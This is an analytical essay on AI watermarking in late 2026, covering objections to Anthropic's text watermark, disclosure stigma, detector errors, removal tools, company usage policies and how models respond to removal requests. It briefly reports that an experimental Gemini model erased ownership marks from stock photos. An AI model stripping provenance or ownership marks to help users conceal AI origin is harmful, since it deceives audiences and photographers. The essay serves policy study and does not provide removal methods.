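Within days of Anthropic announcing a watermark in August 2026, dozens of people had posted on X that they had cancelled Claude because of it, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), which summarises Business Insider's reporting. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy and was one of four users Business Insider interviewed, feared that his own writing would be marked after Claude had only translated it, checked the spelling or fixed the citations, which could cause trouble in universities and workplaces with strict rules on AI.

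Rands in Repose's *No way to opt out* (2026) makes a similar objection. Its author, who wrote the management book *Managing Humans*, had written a new book without AI but used Claude for editing, research and organising data. Even business customers could not opt out of the watermark, and at the time only Anthropic could check for it. The author did not object to marks on computer code, having never claimed to write that code personally.

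Some other objectors had less sympathetic motives. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* notes that some users admitted they wanted to hide their use of AI from clients or teachers who expected human work. Anthropic said it had seen no increase in cancellations since the announcement, so the protest may have been small.

The fear about proofreading is mostly exaggerated, since light corrections barely show up in detection. The fear is more justified for translation and heavy editing, where a reader who sees a positive result may well assume that Claude wrote everything.

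Mike Masnick, who edits Techdirt, argues that watermarking will most harm the people who benefit most from AI, such as non-native English speakers and some disabled people. If a Brazilian researcher writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, a detector can't distinguish its watermark from the one on a paper that Claude made up from a one-line prompt. Masnick would prefer people to distinguish degrees of AI use, and mentions a five-level rating system. He has no sympathy for users who are upset because they can no longer cheat.

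Edwards, writing about the same complaints from fiction writers, thinks social norms, rather than Anthropic, are to blame when third parties draw wrong conclusions from a mark. Anthropic has said openly that a mark shows only that Claude processed the text. She adds that the EU's marking duty would be nearly useless if the law allowed marks only on content made entirely by AI. She advises anyone whose reputation a Claude mark would destroy to avoid using Claude even for part of the work.

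That advice suits a novelist who can hire a human editor, but it is much less helpful to the Brazilian researcher, who may have no other affordable way to publish in English. The watermark may lead her readers to overestimate Claude's role, but removing it would leave them with no sign that Claude was involved. She could explain what happened in a note such as "translated from Portuguese with Claude", and a detector could help by reporting "processed by Claude" rather than "AI-generated".

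A Content Credential can record this kind of detail, but a text watermark can't, so the alternative for text is to omit the watermark in the first place. EU law would let Anthropic omit it for translations and light polishing. Whether to mark a translation is a matter for the provider's marking policy, separate from whether an assistant should remove marks afterwards.

Some readers would object even to that. One commenter on the *Managing Humans* author's post compared any AI in the finished text to watered-down beer, and another was frustrated by books that AI had "barely grazed". These readers wouldn't consider a mark on edited text misleading.

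### The penalty for admitting AI use

Those readers' reactions suggest another motive for removing marks. Even people who understand exactly what the AI did may think less of the work or its author.

The best-known evidence comes from *The transparency dilemma* (2025), in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments on people who disclosed that they had used AI. In every experiment, participants trusted them less than people who didn't disclose it. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives some of the results:

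| Who disclosed AI use | Who judged them | Fall in trust |
|---|---|---|
| A professor who graded with AI | Students | 16% |
| A firm that used AI in its advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

Ober's article, published by the university, puts the total sample at more than 5,000, while *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper on book reviews that summarises earlier research, puts it at more than 3,000. Either is large for this kind of work. The percentages don't show how many clients would leave a designer, but trust fell consistently, even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the result. It fell less among evaluators who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

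Other experiments found that people rate the work itself lower when they are told AI made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes one in which 565 people rated the same paintings. Participants liked them less, and found them less beautiful, novel and meaningful, when they were labelled as AI-made. In an older study of news articles, readers preferred articles labelled as human-written, although the computer-written versions had scored higher for credibility when readers didn't know the source.

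Two studies suggest that the penalty is smaller in some settings. *Know Your Author* (2026) gave readers the same short stories with different labels, and the AI label didn't reliably change their evaluations. Readers did assume that the AI-labelled stories had taken much less time to write, and they enjoyed stories more when they thought the writing had taken longer. The study wasn't designed to detect small effects, so there could still be a slight penalty. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment on news articles, trust fell when the disclosure of AI use was detailed but not when it was a single line, though the single line did make readers more likely to check the sources. About two-thirds of the participants still preferred the detailed version.

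So a designer has good reason to fear losing a client's trust by disclosing AI use. The loss can also be unfair. The people who rated the paintings were looking at the same brushstrokes, and workers who are honest about using AI are penalized while those who keep quiet are not. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), warn that this gives people an incentive to conceal their use of AI.

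An accurate, anonymous mark wouldn't solve the designer's problem, because she needs the client not to know she used AI. But the client may care about things that don't show in the picture, such as the time and judgement he thought he was paying for. Schilke and Reimann's second paper found that disclosure lowers trust partly because people see the work as less committed and less authentic. A client can be mistaken about that, but he is entitled to decide whether the use of AI matters to him, and the designer can't make that decision for him by removing the mark.

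She might also be making things worse for herself. Ober reports that trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use, for example with a detector. The experiments tested explicit disclosure, whereas a watermark stays invisible until somebody looks for it. A person who says nothing and leaves the watermark in place risks this kind of exposure. That risk makes removal tempting, but it also makes disclosing first safer by comparison, since others could still learn of the AI use from the provider's logs or a colleague after the mark is removed.

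The argument about stigma is stronger when it concerns disability. If a writer with severe dyslexia uses AI to turn notes into paragraphs and a detector finds the mark, she may be asked to explain, and an honest answer would reveal medical information she has a right to keep private. An employer or university could prevent this by approving assistive use in advance and not asking for reasons each time. The law could also exempt assistive tools from marking, as California has done until 2029. Either measure would help her without a general service that removes marks for anyone who claims to need it.

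### People accused of using AI

A person can also face an accusation without having used AI at all. The usual cause is a style-based detector, which guesses from phrasing.

These detectors had a poor record early on. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven of them on 91 essays from an English exam for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed more than half of these essays to AI, but they made very few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The result strongly influenced the debate, but it describes products from the first months after ChatGPT's release and shouldn't be used to estimate the error rates of current detectors.

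Later detectors did much better, though they vary widely. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. Only Pangram met a limit of 0.5% on false positives without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. Even at that rate, a university that checked 20,000 student essays written without AI would make about 100 false accusations. The average rate also doesn't show whether some groups of writers are falsely flagged more often than others.

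Fear of AI detectors affects people who are never formally accused. Techdirt's *We're Training Students To Write Worse To Prove They're Not Robots* describes students who changed how they wrote because of detectors, including one who started using AI as a result.

Someone in this position has an excellent reason to want different wording, and her text has no AI-origin mark to remove. An assistant that suggests plainer or more personal phrasing doesn't remove any information about where the text came from.

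Rewording may also harm a student who has been falsely accused of using AI. If she gives Claude her own essay and asks for a version that no detector will flag, Claude chooses many of the words in the new version, so the text carries Claude's watermark. AI has now rewritten her essay, and the watermark supports the accusation. Her dated drafts would be much better evidence. Help that leaves the writing to her, such as pointing out sentences that sound mechanical, is also safer than a full rewrite.

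Watermarks might eventually help people like her, because they don't depend on how plainly or formally someone writes. A missing watermark can't prove her innocence, since much AI text never had one or has lost it. But a university that relied on watermarks alone would have no reason to suspect an essay for sounding like a chatbot.

### Ordinary work that loses marks

Many people who ask for changes that destroy marks have some other purpose. Edwards points out that people constantly edit text, change its format, and add or remove metadata, mostly for legitimate reasons. She removes metadata herself whenever she prepares a Word document to post online.

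In the simplest case, a user wants to convert a file to another format and gets the new file whether or not it keeps the signed record. Extracting the words from a PDF as plain text loses the record, while converting an image from one format to another can keep it.

Translation and accessibility work change the original more. A blind person may want a marked report as an audio recording, and someone with a learning disability may need it in shorter sentences. A simplified version may contain few of the original words, so the old watermark may not survive. But neither person needs an unmarked version, so they lose nothing if the system puts its own mark on the new one. Refusing the request would harm them without protecting anyone.

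Ghostwriting is more contentious. Readers have long accepted that politicians don't write all their own speeches and that celebrities have help with their memoirs. A ghostwriter who uses AI might argue that her trade has always involved hiding who wrote the text, and that an AI mark reveals something everyone involved agreed to keep confidential.

Ghostwriting customarily keeps the writer's identity private, though, and an anonymous AI mark doesn't reveal it. Readers who accept that a senator has a speechwriter haven't thereby agreed to a speech written by a chatbot, although some might not mind. The client may not know about the AI either. A celebrity who pays for a human ghostwriter and receives text from Claude has been misled by the same person who wants the watermark removed. If the client knows about the AI but the publisher doesn't, confidentiality between writer and client doesn't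 entitle them to mislead the publisher.

The EU exempts publishers that take editorial responsibility only from the visible notice to the public. This gives them a good reason not to print a label on the cover, but the hidden mark can remain in the text.

### When the mark itself has to go

Security research is the clearest case of work that requires trying to remove marks, because researchers can't otherwise measure whether a watermark survives an attack. Providers and the public both benefit from the results, and nobody is deceived if the altered files stay in the laboratory. The EU's Code of Practice makes an exception for this research.

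A researcher testing a watermark is justified in removing it only as far as the test requires. She can usually generate her own samples, keep the originals and label the altered copies in her records. She rarely needs to remove the mark from a realistic picture of a public figure that is already circulating online, and she can report how often a watermark fails without publishing the altered files.

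People also have good reason to remove a mark that is false. Someone might attach an "AI-generated" record to a genuine photograph of police violence to discredit it, or an editing program might apply the code for a wholly synthetic picture when AI only removed a speck of dust. The photographer should be able to remove that statement. Correcting the record is better than deleting it, because viewers can then see what was done to the picture. But if the software doesn't allow corrections, the photographer can delete the false statement without depriving anyone of true information.

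However, the statement has to be false, not just unwelcome. Claude's watermark on the Brazilian researcher's translation would be accurate, since Claude was involved. The mark would also be accurate for the novelist who let Claude rework half her chapters, even though she feels it exaggerates Claude's contribution. She can honestly correct her readers' impression by explaining what Claude did, but not by removing the mark.

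## What harm does stripping do, and does refusing prevent any of it?

Removing an accurate mark most obviously harms people who then mistake the content for something it isn't, such as a buyer who pays for a necklace that exists only in an AI-made picture. It also slightly harms everyone who relies on marks, even when the item fools nobody. A designer who strips the mark from a harmless illustration adds to the number of unmarked AI-made pictures, which gives viewers a little less reason to trust any unmarked picture.

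### What a missing mark is worth

To illustrate how this shared damage accumulates, suppose a website hosts 1,000 pictures. Half are AI-made, and 90% of those have a mark. The site then has 550 unmarked pictures, of which 500 are genuine photographs and 50 are AI-made. A visitor who picks an unmarked picture at random has a 9% chance of picking an AI-made one.

If users strip 40% of the marks, another 180 AI-made pictures become unmarked. There are now 730 unmarked pictures, 230 of them AI-made, so the chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made rises to 32%.

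| Share of marks stripped (invented) | Unmarked AI-made pictures | All unmarked pictures | Chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 550 | 9% |
| 10% | 95 | 595 | 16% |
| 20% | 140 | 640 | 22% |
| 40% | 230 | 730 | 32% |

In the example, a mark still reliably shows that a picture is AI-made. Stripping harms people who look at unmarked pictures, and the photographers whose genuine work is among them, because it raises the AI-made share of those pictures from one in eleven to almost one in three.

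Generators that never add marks, and platforms that don't display them, do the same damage as stripping. In their September audit, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms had labelled 61% of AI-made uploads. If half of all pictures were AI-made and platforms labelled 61% of those, an unlabelled picture would have a 28% chance of being AI-made before any stripping. Removing 40% of the labels would raise that chance to 39%, an increase of 11 percentage points, compared with 22 in the first example. Stripping will therefore do more shared damage as labelling improves.

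### What people infer from a label, or from none

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to AI labels. They showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people in the EU and the US. The posts combined true and false claims with human-made and AI-made pictures, in equal numbers. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI-made picture, and a third saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

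When a false claim came with an AI-made picture, participants correctly judged it false 84.9% of the time if the picture had a label and 82.1% of the time if it didn't. That difference is small for any one viewer, but if a false post reached a million people, removing its label could lead 28,000 more of them to believe it. The participants knew their task was to spot false claims, so people scrolling through a feed may react differently.

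The labels also had drawbacks. Compared with the group without labels, participants who saw them were more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made pictures and less likely to believe true claims shown with AI-made pictures. Overall they were slightly worse at telling true from false, though this difference only just reached statistical significance. They seem to have read a label as a sign that the claim was false and, to some extent, a missing label as a sign that it was true, although an AI label doesn't indicate whether a claim is true.

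The same mistake would make people more likely to believe a stripped picture. Some of the research that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that labels can increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label. This resembles what psychologists call the implied truth effect, in which people believe items without warnings more when other items carry them. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. The effect was first found with misinformation warnings, where people assumed that a post without a warning had passed a fact-check. That assumption makes less sense for AI labels, so the posts experiment is the better guide here.

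*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a nationally representative sample of British adults. Participants rated text as less accurate when it had an AI label, but the label had limited effects beyond that. Whether the text argued for one side or presented both made no significant difference.

The evidence on whether labels reduce sharing is mixed. Credibility warnings make people somewhat less willing to share a post, but an experiment by Li and Yang, summarised by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, found that AI labels on articles had no significant effect on sharing intentions. Other studies found less engagement with labelled posts, and Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this could discourage people from disclosing AI use. Stripping a mark may help someone reach a larger audience, but the size of the effect is unknown.

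Unmarked AI work can also get credit that belongs to people. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that without labels, people tend to attribute the works they like to human artists, whether or not a human made them. An AI-made print without its mark can therefore compete with a painter's work and receive the esteem that buyers reserve for painters.

Stripping marks from AI text also harms human authors, because it leaves readers unsure who wrote what. In one experiment, Jakesch and colleagues presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as written either by a person or by AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of both kinds. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes Amazon as such a mixture, where readers may suspect any book because they can't verify its origin.

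### The false-confidence objection

Marks could do more harm than good if people read too much into them. In a Time opinion piece, *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) warns that marks may create a false sense of confidence in content marked as genuine. In the posts experiment, participants in the labelled groups trusted some false claims more, which lends some support to the broader worry.

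This is a serious objection to careless labelling, but it doesn't support removing marks. Once people have begun to trust unmarked content, each removal makes that trust less justified without reducing it. Someone who agrees with Ziv should want checking tools to state plainly that a missing mark doesn't show human origin, and might even oppose marking altogether. Neither position is a reason to remove marks at a user's request.

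*From Forensics to Ecosystems*, by Susser, Thickstun and Vidan of Cornell University, accepts much of the criticism and proposes using watermarks to estimate how much content is AI-made overall. They compare this to testing wastewater for disease, which lets epidemiologists estimate how far an infection has spread in a town without diagnosing any resident. A university could estimate how much of its students' work came from AI and redesign its assessments, without accusing anyone because of a single result. A music service could publish the share of AI-made songs in each genre. Even weak watermarks are useful for this, because errors about individual items matter less when the aim is to estimate a total.

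Stripping would still distort the estimate. In the invented example, a researcher who knew that generators mark 90% of their pictures would count 450 marks and correctly infer that 500 pictures were AI-made. If users stripped 40% of the marks, she would count 270 and infer only 300. She could still follow the trend from year to year as long as the rate of stripping stayed roughly the same.

Susser and colleagues expect less stripping under this approach, because people who face no penalty for a mark have little reason to remove it. They also think a few large providers produce so much of the AI content in circulation that unmarked output from self-hosted models would have little effect on the total. But the approach needs a representative sample of a platform's content, which usually requires the platform's cooperation. It also can't help a buyer who wants to know about one necklace, so item-by-item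 checking is still needed.

### How much fraud has followed removal?

Cases in which a fraudster demonstrably removed an AI mark are hard to find. The closest is a test that journalists ran for a Southern Metropolis Daily investigation into removal tools. 熊 created AI pictures of handmade jewellery and posted them under the name of an invented craft brand, and the platforms labelled them within ten minutes. The reporters then put the same pictures through paid removal tools and reposted them, and no labels appeared. Within days the account had gained several followers, one person had asked how to buy the earrings, and another had proposed working together.

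This shows that stripping can get a fake shop past a platform's checks and in front of interested customers. It doesn't show how many would have paid, or whether a label would have put them off. Better checks might also have caught the pictures. Zheng Jianpeng, technical director of a compliance company in Shenzhen, told 熊 that the tools did not remove genuine hidden watermarks. Other experts said that platforms avoid checking every upload thoroughly because this would be expensive and slow.

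We can learn little about stripping from better-known deceptions. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mention an AI-made picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that caused a dip in the stock market, but they don't report that it ever carried a mark. Mike Masnick of Techdirt goes further and argues that the EU's AI Act targets a threat that "never really materialized".

The shortage of cases is weaker evidence for Masnick's view than it may seem. A stripped picture looks just like one that never had a mark, so an investigator can seldom prove removal without the provider's records or the original file. Europe also began requiring marks only in August 2026. Still, the claim that stripping already enables large-scale fraud is speculation.

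### The removal tools of August 2026

Removal tools appeared long before evidence of fraud did. In October 2025, soon after OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2, 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* found half a dozen websites that could remove a video's visible logo within minutes. Experts feared a wave of scams and disinformation.

When Anthropic announced a text watermark in August 2026, the response came even faster. The most detailed account is The Next Web's *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider. Ansh Aneja, a developer in Tokyo, said he built a remover on the day of the announcement. Within days, Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, released a free open-source tool. He said the first version took about five hours.

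Meyer's project became by far the best known. It had more than 4,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by 13 August and more than 14,000 six days later. Gizmodo's *People Are Rushing to Find Ways to Remove Claude’s AI Text Watermark* put the figure above 15,000 and counted thousands of forks (copies that other developers can modify). US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose by 60% in a week. Stars and searches measure curiosity better than use. Aneja said one version of his tool had gained 8,500 users in a day, but Business Insider couldn't verify this.

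The makers presented themselves as critics of the watermark's design. "I am all for content attribution," Meyer told Business Insider, but he objected that the watermark "treats authorship as a binary thing", since it can mark text that Claude only helped to edit. Sabrina Ramonov, an AI educator who released another free tool, wrote that "AI watermarks punish normal users, not bad actors."

Nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the tools removed the text watermark. Checking requires a detector with the secret key (The Next Web, 2026), and Anthropic had not released one at the time. Most of the tools targeted marks that are easier to remove. According to SC Media, Meyer admitted that the part of his tool meant for the text watermark did not work yet. The Next Web later reported that the tool doesn't guarantee a result.

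Jonniaux (2026) warned in *Watermark sur Claude*, an article for the French technology site Journal du Geek, that websites promising to erase Claude's watermark were a scam. Their customers risked submitting text that still had the watermark while believing it was gone.

Anthropic planned to release a public detection service alongside its next model. Konrad Kollnig, who teaches law and technology at Maastricht University, told Business Insider that a public detector would let anyone check a text, but would also let makers of removal tools find out whether their tools worked. Susser and colleagues call this tension the "detection dilemma". Keeping every detector secret would protect the watermark but make it nearly useless to readers, who need a detector to benefit from it.

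### Would users simply go elsewhere?

Many tools can remove these marks, so a user whose request is refused by an assistant might just go to another website. Thibaud Gloaguen, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, told Business Insider that "there will always be ways to remove the watermark". If he's right, refusing annoys the user without protecting anyone.

Refusing to remove marks prevents very little of the harm done by determined deceivers. Someone who plans to take money for jewellery that doesn't exist is unlikely to give up because an AI system refuses, when a tool that removes the mark costs a few yuan. A propagandist can run an open-weight model with its marking disabled and never have to ask a provider to remove anything. A provider that advertised its refusals as protection against organised fraud would therefore be misleading the public.

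The argument is much weaker for people who would strip a mark only if it took no effort. Susser and colleagues point out that a watermark doesn't have to be perfectly robust to create friction, meaning enough extra cost or trouble to discourage some unwanted uses. The same is true of a refusal. Suppose users would strip 40% of marks if every popular assistant helped, and refusals would prevent half of those removals. In the invented example, the chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made would fall from 32% to 22%. If refusals prevented only a tenth of the removals, it would fall only to 30%.

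The benefit of refusing therefore depends on how many users give up, and there is little direct evidence about that. A provider could measure this for its own marks by checking how often pictures reappear online without the mark after its assistant declined to remove it.

The limited indirect evidence suggests that many people would give up if an assistant refused. Fifteen thousand stars is a lot for a five-hour project, but tiny beside the hundreds of millions of people who use the largest chatbots. Most users never looked for a remover and keep whatever mark the system adds because that is the default. Some of them would presumably accept an unmarked version if the assistant they already had open would produce one in seconds.

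The unreliability of removal tools also discourages their use. A student who would be expelled for submitting AI text has good reason to distrust a free program when she can't confirm that it removed the mark. This deterrent will weaken once public detectors let her check the output.

Refusal would matter more if the removal tools depended on commercial assistants. Meyer is said to have packaged his project as instructions for an AI assistant to follow. The Next Web, SC Media and Gizmodo describe a tool or an open-source project and don't mention such instructions, so the claim is unconfirmed. If it is true, the assistant would do the removal, and a provider could stop the tool from working on its own system by having the assistant decline.

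If friction leads casual users to leave their marks in place while fraudsters still remove theirs, a larger share of the unmarked AI-made pictures will come from people who mean harm. Viewers will also have better reason to trust unmarked pictures in general, which makes each remaining fake more convincing. This is the false-confidence problem again, and it limits how much good refusal can do. But the alternative is to let unmarked AI content become so common that nobody trusts an unmarked picture, which would hurt honest photographers most.

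A provider also has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on how many users give up when refused. It marks a picture so that the audience can tell AI made it. If it then removes the mark because the user doesn't want the audience to know, it takes part in the concealment, even if the user could have removed the mark with another tool.

The provider's help could also be more useful to a deceiver than a hobbyist's help. The provider holds the key to its own watermark, so it could in principle confirm that the removal had worked, which none of the toolmakers could do in August. And if people knew that a leading provider removed its marks on request, they would have less reason to look for those marks.

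But a provider can be complicit only if there is a wrong to take part in. It does nothing wrong by helping a photographer delete a false AI record from a genuine picture, or by helping a researcher test a watermark in a laboratory. It is also much less complicit when a translation happens to destroy another company's watermark.

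## What do AI companies' rules say, and what do their models do when asked?

OpenAI forbids customers of one voice feature from removing the signs that its speech is AI-made. The general usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contain no such ban. Deleting a Content Credential, or rewording a passage to remove its watermark, may still break those policies, but only if it counts as deception or as bypassing a safeguard.

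### The one explicit ban

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include rules for Prompt-to-Voice, which lets developers create a synthetic voice from a written description. Developers must disclose that the speech is AI-generated and "must not intentionally remove or alter OpenAI-provided indicators of AI origin". They must also require their own users to follow these rules.

OpenAI's rule goes further than the clause in the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories of the Code need only forbid tampering with metadata, while OpenAI's phrase "indicators of AI origin" would naturally include the inaudible watermark in the company's audio. OpenAI's rule also lacks the Code's exceptions for research and other legitimate processing, although the word "intentionally" protects a developer whose software removes a mark by accident.

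In other ways, the rule is narrow. It covers only marks that OpenAI added and applies only to this product, so it doesn't bind someone who makes a picture in ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't say why it singles out voices, but phone fraud is a likely reason, since the person who answers a call has no file to check.

### Passing AI work off as human

Most of the relevant rules are about what users tell other people. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and *Europe Terms of Use* both forbid users to represent "that Output was human-generated when it was not".

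A student who strips the watermark from an essay and signs a statement that it is all her own work has clearly broken this rule. It is less clear whether a designer breaks it if he deletes the AI record from an illustration and sends it to a client without comment. OpenAI could argue that he deleted the record to make the client believe the illustration was all his own work, but "represent" more naturally describes making a claim, which he didn't do.

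OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, fill part of this gap. They ban using OpenAI's services for "academic dishonesty", which covers the student even if she signs nothing, and for "deceit", which could cover the designer if his client asked for work done without AI.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids misrepresenting the provenance of AI content by "claiming it was created solely by a human, in order to deceive". This requires both a claim and an intention to deceive, so it probably doesn't cover the designer who stays silent either. Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

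Google's general terms of service are broader. Their examples of deceptive use include "misleading others into thinking that generative AI content was created by a human", according to an excerpt kept by ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies. Of all these rules, this one best fits a person who removes a mark and lets the audience assume a human made the content, because people can mislead without claiming anything.

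Anthropic has changed the wording of its *Usage Policy* since the spring. An older version in ConductAtlas forbade users to impersonate a human by "presenting results as human-generated". The current version, which ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, omits that phrase. It forbids users to impersonate others or invent personas to "falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin". A separate line forbids them to "plagiarize or submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution".

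Suppose a novelist has Claude write chapters and publishes them under her own name without disclosing this. The old wording arguably covered this case. The new rule on misleading audiences doesn't apply, because she hasn't impersonated anyone or invented a persona. The line on AI-assisted work might apply, depending on what "proper" means. She has broken that line if her publisher requires authors to disclose AI use, but her position is unclear if she sells the book directly to readers, because then nobody has set a rule about attribution.

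That line seems to let whoever receives the work, such as a university, employer or journal, set the rules. It would also cover a programmer who submits Claude's code to an open-source project without the AI disclosure the project requires. This is more sensible than a blanket ban on unattributed AI help, because it would not stop the Brazilian researcher whose journal permits AI translation. It does little for readers who would care about AI use but cannot set rules.

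In August, Konrad Kollnig of Maastricht University similarly said that Anthropic's terms did not appear to stop people from making or sharing removal tools, The Next Web reported. But he said a user who removed a mark to present AI work as their own could be in trouble. Under the new wording, the student could still be in trouble, but it is less certain that the novelist could.

Anthropic has firmer disclosure rules for some uses. Businesses must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and when AI produced the individual medical or legal advice they receive. A clinic giving such advice would therefore have to tell the patient that AI was involved, even if the text had lost its watermark. The notice doesn't have to name Anthropic or Claude.

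### Is a watermark a "protective measure"?

All three companies also forbid users from bypassing their safeguards. If a watermark counts as a safeguard, removing it breaks the rules even when nobody is deceived.

| Document | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's terms of use, in both versions | Bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations we put on our Services" |
| OpenAI's usage policies | "circumventing our safeguards" |
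| Anthropic's usage policy | Interfering with "capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails established within our products" without authorisation |
| Anthropic's consumer terms | "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" |
| Google's generative AI policy | "Circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters" |
| Google's terms of service | "bypassing our systems or protective measures" |

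Edwards found nothing in Anthropic's consumer terms that applied directly to Guillaume Meyer's removal tool, but plenty that Anthropic could interpret as covering it, including the line in the table. The argument for this broad reading is that Anthropic adds the watermark partly so that people aren't misled, and removing it defeats that protection.

The surrounding text suggests the opposite. Anthropic's examples are viruses, malware, spam and attacks that overload a service. OpenAI puts its ban next to one on bypassing rate limits, and Google's policy gives the example of manipulating a model into breaking the rules. These are all things people do to the company's service. Someone who edits a paragraph in a word processor after closing the chat isn't doing anything to that service. OpenAI also assigns its rights in the output to the user, which makes it harder to describe the finished text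 as part of the service.

The narrower reading is more convincing for marks that people remove on their own computers. It wouldn't protect someone who interfered with the generator so that it never added the mark, because that tampers with the product. It also wouldn't protect someone who tried to work out a watermark's secret key, because OpenAI separately forbids users to reverse engineer its algorithms and systems, or to help others do so.

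A broad reading of these rules would also threaten useful research. OpenAI's usage policies ban both circumvention and "unsolicited safety testing", so a university team that tested ChatGPT's watermarks without asking might break both rules. OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners, and Anthropic can authorise tests in advance, but researchers who need a company's permission are less independent of it. The Code of Practice exempts research from its removal clause without requiring such permission. An explicit rule about marks, with the same exemption, would be fairer than broadly applying a rule written for hackers.

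Removing a mark can also break the rules of the company whose AI is used to remove it. Anthropic forbids users to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". A developer who makes a recording with OpenAI's Prompt-to-Voice and intentionally uses Claude to remove OpenAI's mark breaks both companies' terms. This argument is much weaker for a ChatGPT picture, because OpenAI has no equally explicit rule against removing the mark from one.

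Toolmakers may have no contract with the company whose marks they target. Edwards thinks Meyer probably has one with Anthropic, in which case the company could suspend his account or sue him for breach of contract. She says such threats usually have little effect because people can open a new account and hide their identity, but Meyer released his tool under his own name. She doubts that Anthropic would want the bad publicity of suing him.

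### Where is the clause the signatories promised?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised to prohibit intentional removal of metadata marks when they signed the Code of Practice. The Code accepts a prohibition in a system's documentation, so a company can leave it out of its usage policy without breaching the Code.

The help pages that a curious user would be likely to read also contain no rule against removing the marks. Anthropic explains what Claude's marks are, which models add them and how they can be lost, but doesn't tell users to leave them alone. It has separate documentation on the credentials in generated files. OpenAI's help page on its marks is similar. In its *EU AI Act* guidance, OpenAI tells business customers that its marks are "easy to carry-forward", which encourages them to keep the marks but doesn't oblige them to.

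The gap in Google's generative AI policy is partly excusable, because Google last changed the policy about 18 months before the Code was finalized. Anthropic and OpenAI brought revised usage policies into force in November 2026, months after the Code came out, but neither added a sentence about marks. OpenAI's changelog mentions new text on training rival models, protecting children and high-stakes uses.

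A prohibition in technical documentation may satisfy the Code, but few users will know about it when they ask a chatbot to delete an AI record. It would also be hard to suspend someone's account fairly for breaking a rule that the main policy doesn't mention. OpenAI's voice terms already contain most of the wording it needs to add the rule to its main policy.

### The marks users are free to remove

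Companies give users much more control over visible labels. Google lets them turn off Gemini's logo, and Microsoft adds no visible or spoken label to AI content made in Microsoft 365 unless the user turns the labels on. Either way, Microsoft writes some information about the use of AI into the metadata of images, video and audio, which might include the model, the app or the time. OpenAI will put a visible mark on a ChatGPT picture if the user asks for one in the prompt.

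These settings suggest that the companies are willing to let users decide whether a visible mark appears, but want to keep control of the marks that detectors read.

Microsoft reminds users on the same page that its Code of Conduct forbids generating or sharing deceptive AI content. A user can therefore leave the label off a birthday card, but may not use the setting to pass off an invented news photograph as real.

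### Rules for the model itself

Usage policies cover what people may do. Companies also publish documents about how their models should behave, and these matter more for how a model responds to a request to remove AI marks. One of them, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), distinguishes root-level rules from defaults, which users or developers can override.

Whether a model removes a mark could depend on who can override the rule protecting it. If keeping a Content Credential is a default that users can override, a model told to "remove the AI record" should comply. The default would still protect the record whenever the user hadn't mentioned it. Under a root-level rule, the model would keep the record whatever the user wanted, even if the record was false. A default that only developers could change would let a newsroom's software correct false records without letting members of the public delete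 true ones.

The Model Spec also discusses models that misunderstand a task, such as an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". A request to "clean up this photo" carries a similar risk. The user probably wants a speck of dust removed, but the assistant might also delete the metadata, which is evidence the user didn't ask it to remove.

OpenAI says in the same document that model behaviour alone can't deal with every risk. Marking is a good example, since software outside the model can sign a new picture regardless of how the model handles provenance.

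These documents leave users responsible for what agents do. Anthropic requires users to ensure their agents follow its usage policy, including when the agents act through browsers and other tools. OpenAI's service terms make users responsible for the actions of Dots, its personal agents, and for the content they share. If an agent resizes an AI-made picture, removes the picture's credential in the process and posts the result, the user is responsible for the post, even if she didn't know the picture had a credential.

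### What models have done when asked

In the case people usually cite, users found in March 2025 that Google's experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash would erase ownership marks from stock photos. Digital Camera World's *AI could be stealing your photos in more ways than one* reported that Claude and OpenAI's models refused the same kind of request.

This doesn't show that those models would also have protected AI-origin marks. Copyright law gives a company a reason to make its model refuse to remove a photographer's mark, and few places have a comparable law about AI marks. The evidence was also informal, mostly screenshots from Reddit, and the Gemini model was a test version that lacked other guardrails too, such as those against producing pictures of celebrities and trademarked characters. All of this happened before the EU's marking duty applied, and the companies have since replaced the models.

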